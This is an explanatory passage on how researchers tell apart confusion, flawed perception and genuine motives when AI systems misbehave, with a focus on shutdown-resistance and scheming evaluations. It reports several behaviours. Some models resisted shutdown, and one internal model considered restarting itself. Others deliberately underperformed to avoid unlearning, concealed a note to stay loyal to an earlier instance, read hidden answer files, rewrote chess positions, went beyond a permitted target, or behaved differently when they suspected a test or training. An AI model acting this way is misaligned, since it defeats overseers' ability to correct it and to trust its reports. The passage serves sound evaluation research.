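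#### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues also added objects that look like goals. In one set of mazes, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. They then removed the door but left the key, which was no longer needed. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal steps were towards the key.

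The 75% is weaker evidence of attraction to the key than it sounds, because it is a share of only the non-optimal steps. About 97% of the model's steps were optimal, so only around 2 steps in 100 were both non-optimal and towards the key. In an open space, roughly half of all possible steps bring an agent closer to any given square, so the baseline for the 75% is nearer to 50% than to zero. Some of the keys that the model collected may also have been on a shortest route, where picking them up added no extra steps.

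Another set of mazes had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. A matching set without the key would show how often the model takes that route anyway, but the published comparison reports success rates and path overlap instead. The model succeeded in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 100 pairs of runs.

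The model navigated the first set of mazes almost perfectly, so a breakdown of ability is a poor explanation for its detours there. It also hadn't adopted collecting keys as its main goal, unlike the agent in the keys-and-chests game, which went out of its way to collect every key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions.

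A model that fetches the key may be following the instructions too literally. Even in the mazes without a door, the prompt explained how keys and doors work and said that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. A tester could delete the passage about keys, and if the attraction disappeared, it came from the prompt. The tester could also keep the passage but call the object a "blick", which would show whether the attraction came from what the model had learned about keys.

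### Reading the model's own map

A model may take a step that looks wrong because it misperceives the maze. If it places the goal two squares too far to the left and heads there efficiently, its route-finding and its goal are both intact and only its perception has failed. This is hard to distinguish from a wrong goal by behaviour alone.

Arghal and colleagues looked for an internal picture of the maze using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. They trained a probe to predict what was in each square from the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. It was right for about 70% of squares. It located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest mazes, but was poor at finding walls. On 11 by 11 mazes, its accuracy was 76%, compared with 39% for a simpler probe that could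 only add up weighted signals.

The researchers then worked out the best step according to each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. They take this as evidence that many of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The share ranged from 88% in fairly open mazes to 37% in the densest ones. Both figures are above rough estimates of chance agreement. In an open maze, two of the four possible steps are often equally good, so a random step would fit the map about half the time. In a maze with a single route, a random step would fit about a quarter of the time.

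Other results count against the explanation. Of all the model's steps, 87% were right in the real maze but only 82.5% were right on the decoded map, so the real maze predicts the model's behaviour better. Most of the steps that were wrong on the map (between 61% and 87%, depending on the size of the maze) were right in the real maze. Nothing in the decoded map would lead the model to take those steps, so it must have used information that the probe missed, perhaps about the walls. When the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, the maps fitted more of its steps, but a more permissive map will fit more steps whatever the model is doing. Some of the "wrong" steps probably reflect a mistaken picture of the maze, but the 57.9% is not a reliable estimate of how many.

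A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, Arghal and colleagues ran the model on two versions of a maze with the goal or the model in different places, and copied internal activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer's activity never changed the model's next step in 456 trials, while copying all layers at once always did. But copying all layers is close to showing the model the other maze, so it reveals little about where the map is or how the model uses it.

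### Probes for the goal itself

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for how a model represents its next goal rather than how it represents the world. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for writing code, prompts that listed two to four small tasks, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose output represented the next task. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones.

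To read this output, they inserted it into a separate run of the same model, which had no other information about the job, and asked what operation was under way. At the indentation of the new line, three tokens before the code for the job began, the description matched what the model went on to write in the original run more than 90% of the time. Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones.

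They also inserted the heads' output on one program into a half-written program in another programming language. The heads' output on a Python program made the model carry out the same task in C++ up to 96% of the time. The two programs use different words, so the heads seem to represent the task itself and not how to do it in a particular language.

This would help diagnose failures. Suppose a model gets a strangely formatted request to check for palindromes and writes code that fails to do so. If the probe's output is "check for palindromes" and the code is a muddled attempt at that, the model had the right goal but could not carry it out. If the output is "count the words" and the code counts words correctly, the model was pursuing the wrong goal. Sen Sharma and colleagues demonstrated the method mainly on ordinary coding tasks. A tester would first have to check that the probe still works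 on strange requests, because the experiments with CLIP showed that readable features can appear in a network's activity even when its input is pure noise.

Each of their "goals" is only the next step in a list that the prompt has already spelled out, and the researchers think the model keeps rereading the list instead of holding a plan in memory. Finding such a step doesn't show that the model has a lasting aim that it brings to every task.

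### When the measurement creates an unnatural state

Copying activity from one run into another can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, just as filling a cat's outline with elephant skin produces an unnatural image. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that two numbers describe a network's internal state, and that all natural states lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). Taking the first number from the natural state (1, 0) and the second from the natural state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They found similar departures from the natural range in three methods commonly used on real networks.

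Some departures are harmless because the changed part of the state doesn't affect the later layers. Others produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network with three internal units that answers "A" if any unit is active. Natural examples of A activate the first or the second unit, and natural examples of B activate none. A common technique is to add the average difference between the two classes to an example of B and see whether the answer changes to "A". Here it does, but for one of the two examples of B, the change activates only the third unit, which no natural example activates. A researcher who saw only the answer would think the experiment had found how the network recognises A.

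An altered state can also look harmless in one context but change the network's answer in another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered states are from natural ones and repeating the test in several contexts. They also adapt a training method that keeps altered states closer to the natural range, but warn that this reduces the risk without removing it.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automates part of this check for reward models, the networks that score answers during training. It records the normal range of each component's activity and flags inserted activity that falls too far outside that range. The default limit is a distance of 2 on a scale that accounts for normal variation. If the flagged activity also has a sizeable effect on the output, the library marks the result as possibly spurious. Ordinary activity can also exceed this limit when a component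 has many dimensions, so a user should first check how often the tool flags unaltered runs.

Experiments that remove information need the same care. When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented 122 attention heads from reading the task, the model could still do most of the jobs. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. The larger set may be needed to pursue the next job, or blocking so many heads may have disrupted the network in general. Testing the altered model on something unrelated to the jobs would help distinguish these explanations.

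Arghal and colleagues included a control for this kind of damage. They copied activity between pairs of mazes with the same best next step, so the model's step should have stayed the same if the copying left its abilities intact. It stayed the same in all 144 trials.

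## Language model agents: confusion, a motive, or a recognised test

Outside testers usually can't see inside a company's language models, so they mostly have to judge why a model misbehaved from how its behaviour changes with the prompt. The best-documented dispute is about agents that interfered with an attempt to switch them off mid-task. The agents might have been confused about which instruction took priority, had a motive for staying on, or taken the scenario for a test.

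### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems in more than 100,000 trials. Partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and answered later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

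Like the picture of a cat with elephant skin, the test puts two things in conflict that usually occur together. In ordinary work, a model can both finish the task and accept the user's decisions, but the shutdown notice forces a choice between them. If the model carries on, the task outweighed the notice in that episode. But it would carry on whether its goal was to survive or only to finish its maths.

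In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers describe varying a similar set-up in 2025, mainly with their own Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted Gemini as complying only if its next action was to ask for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| The shutdown notice comes without warning | 7% |
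| The instructions mention a possible notice and say to comply | 84% |
| The instructions also put shutdown above every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% in the first row is based on a strict rule that counted even handing in answers early or saving results as a failure to comply, so the other 93% of episodes may not all have been attempts to fight the shutdown. In the second version, Gemini sometimes only looked through the files and sometimes tried to interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Whenever it failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or at least avoid losing its progress.

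The last two rows are the best evidence against a wish to survive for its own sake. A model with that wish should resist most when it faces deletion and should still resist when the maths is over, but Gemini did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials of each of the last three versions. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does, but they did not rule out a mild preference that this test is too noisy to detect. Even 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

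Two changes to the instructions separated the 84% result from the 100% result. The new instructions gave shutdown priority and told Gemini to keep asking for problems. The researchers added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Confusion about how to comply therefore accounts for some of the 16 points and confusion about priorities for the rest, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

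Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. Thorstad reports that telling models to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but left it at 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's resistance only to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instructions put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". The Google DeepMind researchers then ran Palisade's prompts in their own set-up and found that they worked less well than the Google DeepMind prompts, so small differences in wording evidently matter.

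Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic risk from these results. They come from one task with nothing serious at stake, and most of the resistance that remained after clarification came from a single model. Thorstad adds that Google DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the resistance completely. However, Google DeepMind's researchers did not test Grok 4, so nobody has shown that their wording would remove that model's remaining 2%.

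### Does obeying a clear order rule out the motive?

Critics replied in the comments on Google DeepMind's post that a model can have a motive and still obey an order that conflicts with it. One suggested that the models recognise that staying on would help with many goals but give more weight to a direct instruction. If so, the clearer prompt overrode the motive without removing it. The same critic expected such a prompt to fix only the behaviour it mentions. A model that accepts shutdown because someone told it to might still do something else its user would object to, such as reporting the user to the authorities.

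The critic was drawing on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. One of the researchers answered by distinguishing a narrow form from a general one. In the narrow form, a shutdown would prevent the model from finishing its current task. In the general form, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought the narrow form and ordinary instruction-following explained all the results, so there was no reason to assume the general form as well.

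The critic was not reassured, because the narrow form would recur under almost any goal, even if no goal lasted beyond one session. The researcher thought that goals supplied by a prompt are much safer, since the same prompt can also set limits that take precedence. They disagree mostly about future systems. Both accept that the models in the experiment were trying to finish the maths and that they yielded to a clear enough order.

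Another commenter proposed a more informative test. Someone could give the model a goal through fine-tuning instead of through its instructions, and then see whether it resists an order to shut down when no other instruction conflicts with that order. The researchers expected more resistance in that case but did not run the test.

IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes similar reasoning outside a staged conflict, in a model that OpenAI was using internally as a researcher's assistant. The model learned from a workplace conversation that a system update would shut down the instance it was running on. It considered arranging its own restart from outside, then dropped the idea. Instead it saved notes for a handover, warned the researcher about the interruption, asked for a missing access key and moved itself to the new set-up. Marcus Williams, a safety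 researcher at OpenAI, said that this did not amount to misalignment, but that a model that plans around a shutdown could make other incidents more serious. A wish to keep helping the researcher explains the model's behaviour just as well as a wish to survive.

### Reading too much into a transcript

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, suggest a control to test how much of the shutdown result is due to shutdown itself. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. It may waver between them, and nobody would find that alarming. A model told to solve every problem and also to shut down is in a formally equivalent position. If models ignored the later message equally often in dessert and shutdown trials, say 30% of the time, the threat of shutdown would have had no effect on that rate.

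Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but her trainers did not work out how often such apt pairs of signs would occur by chance. Another chimpanzee, Nim, produced a sixteen-sign "sentence" that was a repetitive request for an orange. Excitement faded when the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

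They see the same weaknesses in parts of the research on scheming: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and words such as "pretending" that assume a motive. One of their examples is a study of models that cheated at chess against a strong program. The researchers counted an unexpected move as a possible hack, reasoning that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. But a model that is bad at chess also makes unexpected moves. The claim of cheating still holds up for o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, tried this in 8% of games.

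Summerfield and colleagues want tests for scheming that can also show when the behaviour has a more ordinary explanation, such as a mistake or an instruction the model was following. They do not argue that scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

### Altering the prompt to find a motive

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues describe a method for such tests. They first read many transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, to collect possible motives. Then they look for a change to the prompt or setting under which two of those motives would lead to different behaviour. They make the change, read the new transcripts to see whether the model understood it as intended, and revise the change if it didn't. Finally, they check the result with methods that could go wrong in different ways, such as questioning the model afterwards or regenerating parts of its reasoning.

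In one case, R1 took a maths test and found a document saying that if it got more than half of the arithmetic right, its developers would not deploy it and would instead train it to unlearn the skill. R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. It could do the sums, because when the researchers attached the penalty to low scores instead, it scored 50% or less in only 1% of runs. A goal-directedness score would show that R1 was not using its skill, but not why.

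R1's reasoning suggested an explanation other than self-preservation. The prompt said that the test would determine whether R1 could be deployed, and the document said that high scores ruled out deployment, so R1 often inferred that the user wanted a low score. Singh and colleagues clarified the user's intention in two ways. In one version, they removed the sentence about deployment and marked the passage on consequences as for developers only. In the other, they moved that passage into a record of past edits, with a note that the consequences still applied but models were not supposed to see them. Deliberate underperformance fell to as little as 4.2% in R1, and from 31.6% to 0% in o3.

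Singh and colleagues conclude that confusion explains nearly all of the underperformance. They are probably right, but both edits also made the threat less prominent and more or less told the model to disregard it. Critics of the shutdown experiments could object that R1 had a mild wish to avoid unlearning and gave it up when the document implied that it should. A tester could check this by keeping the clarified wording and replacing unlearning with something trivial, such as a new typeface for the report. If the scores stayed the same, the threat was not affecting them.

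In the second case, R1 had to complete a maths test and then say whether it had noticed anything suspicious. The files included a note in which an earlier instance of R1 said it had swapped the real questions for easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 hid this in 46.9% of runs. When the note instead said that the earlier instance had swapped the questions for fun, R1 almost always reported it, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that R1 did not think the question covered the note.

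R1 might have hidden the swap because it objected to weapons or because it was siding with its earlier self. To separate these motives, the researchers kept the reason for the swap the same but made a whistleblowing employee responsible for it. R1's concealment rate fell to 7.4%, about a sixth of its former rate, while the rates for other models fell by at most half. Greater trust in its own note does not explain R1's result, because its reasoning questioned the note about equally often in both versions (12.2% and 16.6% of runs).

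The researchers also regenerated R1's reasoning while rejecting every sentence about who had written the note, which lowered concealment from 46.9% to 33.0%. This supports their view that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier self, but changing the culprit lowered concealment much more. Either R1 took account of the author without writing about it, or changing the culprit altered the situation in some other way. The note's last line expressed the hope that the reader would understand. When the researchers removed that line or replaced it with an invitation to decide independently, R1 concealed the swap much less often, so part of its apparent loyalty was a response to a request for loyalty.

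### What else did the alteration change?

An edit to a prompt can fail without any outward sign. For the maths test, Singh and colleagues first tried to clarify the prompt by adding a sentence that said the aim was to measure the model's maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In many transcripts, it mentioned the new sentence and then treated the document as the better guide to what it should do. Without the transcripts, a reader might have concluded that R1 understood the request and had a motive for defying it.

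An edit can also remove one cause and add another. In a different test, a model had up to 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program returned "higher" or "lower", but this hint was right only 70% of the time. The program's code revealed which file contained the number. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, read the file in 76.8% of runs. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, the rate fell to 56.5%. But in the casual version, the model's reasoning more often treated the task as a security puzzle in which the goal is to find the hidden file. The edit lowered the stakes but also added a new reason to read the file, so the stakes may matter more than the 20-point drop suggests.

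Honest play had almost no chance in this game. The most information that an answer can carry when it is right 70% of the time is

$$1 + 0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

Fifteen such answers carry at most about 1.8 bits, and identifying one number out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. A lucky exact guess helps only a little. When the researchers made the answers fully reliable, so that the model could win by repeatedly halving the range, it read the file in only 8.1% of runs. Most of the cheating was therefore a response to a task the model couldn't do honestly, and a tester who never varied the difficulty might have mistaken it for a general inclination to cheat.

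Kimi K2 Thinking gave contradictory answers when the researchers questioned it afterwards. It called reading the file legitimate about 80% of the time when they asked about its own run, but never when they described the same action in the third person.

Changing one thing at a time can also hide a real cause. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, was asked to improve a company's email to investors. The company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and the model added a warning in 65% of runs. When the researchers changed the company's country to Sweden, the rate fell only to 59%. But once they had removed the ethical, legal and honesty-related reasons for concern, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. Those stronger reasons had masked the effect of the country.

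After building more than 20 such tests, the team settled on five design principles. The behaviour should have several plausible causes, and the model's known habits from training should not already predict it. The instructions should have only one reasonable reading. The setting should not include both a bad action and an excuse for it, and the situation should be one that could really arise. The team's own tests don't always meet these standards. The purpose of the maths test was ambiguous, and the note from R1's earlier self included a justification.

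*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on the same approach, covers six test settings. Nobody knows the true motive in any of them, so the researchers use agreement between independent experiments as their standard of proof. The paper concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it is disposed towards less effort. The researchers are less confident about whether the model believes it is going against the user's wishes. They found no sign of such a belief, but their experiments repeatedly left open other explanations for its absence.

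*AM-Bench* (2026) scores whether a model misbehaved separately from whether it understood what it was doing. In one run, an agent had received an email requiring staff to use a system's web page, but it made a batch of changes through a programming interface to be more efficient. The benchmark counted this as misbehaviour, although the agent's written reasoning showed only a partial grasp of the situation. For GPT-5.5, three versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, misbehaviour came with partial understanding more often than with full understanding. These episodes look more like carelessness or confusion than a plan, unless the models understood more than they wrote down.

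### Twelve changes in eleven settings

Case studies show what mattered in one scenario. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) looked for causes that hold across many scenarios. They considered two rival explanations for reports of models resisting shutdown. Models might have a general tendency to protect themselves, or testers might be able to push them into almost any behaviour with a carefully crafted prompt. If models do have this general tendency, adding or removing a threat should change how they behave in many different settings.

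The researchers built 11 settings, such as an assistant that could suppress a message recommending its own replacement, and varied 12 factors in each. Six factors were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These included a conflict between its goal and its users' goals, a threat to replace it, and human review of its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions to avoid misbehaving. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They call the behaviour "unsanctioned" instead of "misaligned" because "misaligned" suggests a motive.

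They modelled the probability of unsanctioned behaviour as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+c_1+\dots+c_{12})}}$$

where $b$ is the starting tendency of a particular model in a particular setting, and each $c$ is the effect of one factor. Each factor multiplies the odds by $e^{c}$. If a goal conflict multiplies the odds by 1.5, for example, a 10% rate of unsanctioned behaviour rises to about 14%.

To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much better the model fits the data with the strategic factors alone ($A'$), with the others alone ($B'$) and with all twelve ($C'$):

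$$\text{strategic share} = \frac{A'-B'+C'}{2C'}$$

If these improvements were 60, 50 and 100, the strategic share would be 55%. Most of the models had a strategic share between 30% and 70%. UK AISI's summary of the work, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, acknowledges that a different choice of factors might have produced a different split, so "about half" means little without knowing which factors were chosen.

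The individual factors are more informative. Where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. The effects of threats were less consistent. Whether the behaviour would achieve anything made little difference, although it should matter a great deal to an agent trying to bring about an outcome. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that they conveyed this factor more subtly than the others and don't know whether the models detected it.

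Some features irrelevant to the task also affected the results. Adding unrelated text to the prompt made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's models misbehave less. A tester who used only one company's models and one prompt length could easily mistake this effect for evidence about the models' motives.

Even the expected effects can have harmless causes. Goal conflict had its largest effect on recent Claude models in a setting where the user wanted an urgent email opposing a purchase. Failing to send the email counted as unsanctioned behaviour, but the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which is a sensible response to a tense situation.

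UK AISI reads the results as support for the claim that earlier cases of misbehaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper says that it provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions, because the researchers never modelled what the systems believed or wanted. This more cautious reading is better, because the experiment shows that goal conflicts affect behaviour but not whether they do so by giving the model a motive or by drawing its attention to an option.

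At first the researchers' settings produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so they had to adjust them until some appeared. Such adjustments can make a factor seem to affect behaviour when it doesn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, with or without a threat. A researcher writes 20 versions of a threatening scenario, runs each one 20 times and keeps the version with the most misbehaviour. By chance, that version will probably show at least three bad runs, or 15%. When the researcher removes the threat and reruns the scenario, the rate drops back to around 5%, so the threat seems to have tripled it. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out each adjustment on random combinations of factors and random models.

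### When the model suspects a test

When a model recognises a test, its behaviour may reveal little about what it would do elsewhere, even though the model is not confused in the ordinary sense. In the shutdown experiments, Gemini's reasoning often suggested that the notice might be a trick, or that the real puzzle was to finish the maths in spite of it. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a visitor finds the key to the next door and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. Most visitors would assume the announcement was part of the game.

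Google DeepMind used Gemini to classify the reasoning in the episodes where Gemini had not complied, and people checked a sample of the results. Suspicion that the notice was part of the challenge appeared in 33% of these episodes when the notice came without warning, and in 89% when the instructions had mentioned it. Non-compliance was much rarer after the warning, so suspicious non-compliance fell from about 31% to 14% of all episodes. The 89% suggests that puzzle-solving accounts for much of the resistance that remained after the warning. Establishing this would also require knowing how often the same suspicion appeared when Gemini complied. If that figure were also 89%, suspicion would not explain why Gemini complied in some episodes and not in others.

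Singh and colleagues distinguish noticing that a scene is artificial from working out what it measures. Only the second allows a model to tailor its behaviour to the test. In some runs of the investor email scene, Kimi K2.5 remarked that the scene might be a test. It behaved almost exactly the same in those runs as in the others, so the researchers concluded that it had only noticed the artificial setting.

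Language models are especially likely to flag an input as a possible test when it is unnatural. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but took the result as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

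In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests of language model agents more realistic. In the tests they started from, one model plays the user and the computer system while another, the target, responds. They added a step where a copy of the target criticises each draft turn for signs of a test, the first model revises it, and the copy picks the most natural version. The target then compared the finished transcript with one from real use and chose the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test half the time.

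| Target model | Test chosen as more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four models could still usually spot the test. For coding tasks, placing the target inside the software that real coding agents use also helped, and the two techniques worked best together.

A model that can tell test transcripts from others when asked may still not suspect a test while it is working. Summerfield and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones but cannot detect whether its own computer is indoors. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat the sorting score as close to an upper limit on test recognition, and unprompted remarks about testing as a lower limit.

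Greater realism also changed what the tests measured. In the original tests, much of GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was taking drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found proof of wrongdoing and had no person to turn to. The realistic versions did not include that situation, and GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it complied with harmful requests hidden in routine work, though it had refused the blunt requests in the original tests. So a change in score after such a revision doesn't show that the models' suspicion that they were being tested had distorted the old score.

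Suspicion probably made Gemini's behaviour look worse, but the main worry with newer models is that it makes their behaviour look better. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. A model could score 0% because it respects limits or because it recognised the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the result alongside the findings on test recognition.

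Apollo Research, an independent group that tested Astra before its release, said that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer, an online publication about AI. Astra mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being tested. It also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may have recognised more tests than it mentioned. Testers therefore can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which Astra voiced a suspicion.

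Some models also consider whether they are in training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found this in GLM-5.3 while reviewing ordinary tests that did not mention training. In some transcripts, the model reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and so become more likely later, and it considered this when deciding what to do. In these examples, it seemed to be protecting goals that its developers would approve of. But a model with goals they would not approve of could use the same reasoning to behave well for as long as it thought it was being trained.

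## What behaviour alone cannot settle

A model that behaves well because it has good goals can produce the same transcript as one that behaves well to protect bad goals, and more transcripts may not help distinguish them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that any behaviour is compatible with any goal unless the observer assumes something about how the system turns goals into actions. Their paper is about AI systems that try to learn what people want, but the proof applies to any system that acts.

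They describe a system by its policy, $\pi$ (its action in every situation), its reward function, $R$ (its goal, as a score for each action), and its planner, $p$. The planner is whatever turns the goal into a policy, and it includes all the system's skills, biases and malfunctions. The observer sees only $\pi$ and looks for a pair that satisfies

$$p(R) = \pi$$

A wrong goal is a fault in the reward function $R$, and a breakdown of ability is a fault in the planner $p$. Diagnosing odd behaviour therefore means splitting the policy $\pi$ into these two parts.

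Suppose a program steers a mouse along a short corridor with cheese at the left end, and the mouse moves right from every square. At least four pairs of goal and ability would explain this.

| Planner | Score for moving left | Score for moving right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest score | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Takes the action with the lowest score | 0 | −1 | Right |
| Always moves right and ignores the scores | 0 | 0 | Right |
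| Aims for the highest score but confuses left with right | 1 | 0 | Right |

The first row is a perfect planner with a goal made to fit the behaviour, since the mouse gets a point for doing what it does anyway. The second is a perfect anti-planner with the opposite goal. In the third row, the planner never uses the scores, so they could be anything, including a large reward for cheese, which is enough to prove that any goal is possible. The last row is a breakdown of the kind a tester might suspect after flipping the program's view.

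### Why more tests and simpler explanations do not help

If the tester moves the cheese to the right end and the mouse still goes right, the last row is wrong, because a program that confused its directions would now go left. The first three rows still fit. They would also have fitted if the mouse had gone left, because the tester could have rewritten them to reward or dictate that move. New environments can therefore rule out some explanations, but not these three. Armstrong and Mindermann assume in their proof that the observer already knows what the system does in every situation, so further tests would add nothing.

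Other kinds of ambiguity about goals are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, so the scale of the rewards doesn't need to be known. For the agent trained on red doors, a blue door can help show whether its goal is red objects or doors, but only if the agent is good at reaching whatever it seeks. A tester who sees it go to a red object and concludes that red was its goal is assuming that it plans competently.

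Preferring the simplest explanation does little to identify the goal if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program, as in the prior that Orseau and colleagues considered. For any pair of planner and goal that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the goal reproduces the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The first three pairs are all close to this minimum, because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. Changing the sign of both planner and goal also takes very little code, so simplicity barely distinguishes a goal from its opposite.

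The explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer than a degenerate one. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full explanation of one person's goals and biases would need to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, a degenerate pair takes 10,050 and the reasonable explanation takes 12,000. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the degenerate pair is $2^{1950}$ times as probable as the reasonable explanation.

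This last step is a conjecture with supporting examples but no proof. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as picking the highest score, have short programs. Their conjecture may also be less plausible for simple AI systems than for people. If a program takes the shortest route to a corner, "finds shortest routes, and its goal is the corner" may be about the shortest description of it. Even then, the reasonable explanation would only be as simple as the degenerate ones, not simpler.

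Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard pairs, but an observer could build others that divide the complexity in any proportion.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as a likely goal or a roughly rational way to pursue it.

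Software that infers goals from behaviour often assumes noisy rationality, meaning that a system is more likely to take actions that better serve its goal. This assumption rules out the anti-planner and the planner that ignores its goal. The goal-seekers in Langosco and colleagues' grid test rely on a similar assumption and on a prior that limits the possible goals to squares on the grid. But noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, so the software can mistake a consistent error for a goal. For example, it could infer that someone who forgets an umbrella every rainy day enjoys getting wet.

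In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a very strong hand that only one pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing confidently. Alice calls his bet, so the player with the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Looking inside the system is another way to break such a tie.

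If Alice were a program, an observer could check in the code whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when its chance of winning is above or below one half. This check works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. Probes of a neural network's internal activity depend on the same kind of assumption about what the activity represents. An observer could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but would have to assume that her goal stays the same from hand to hand.

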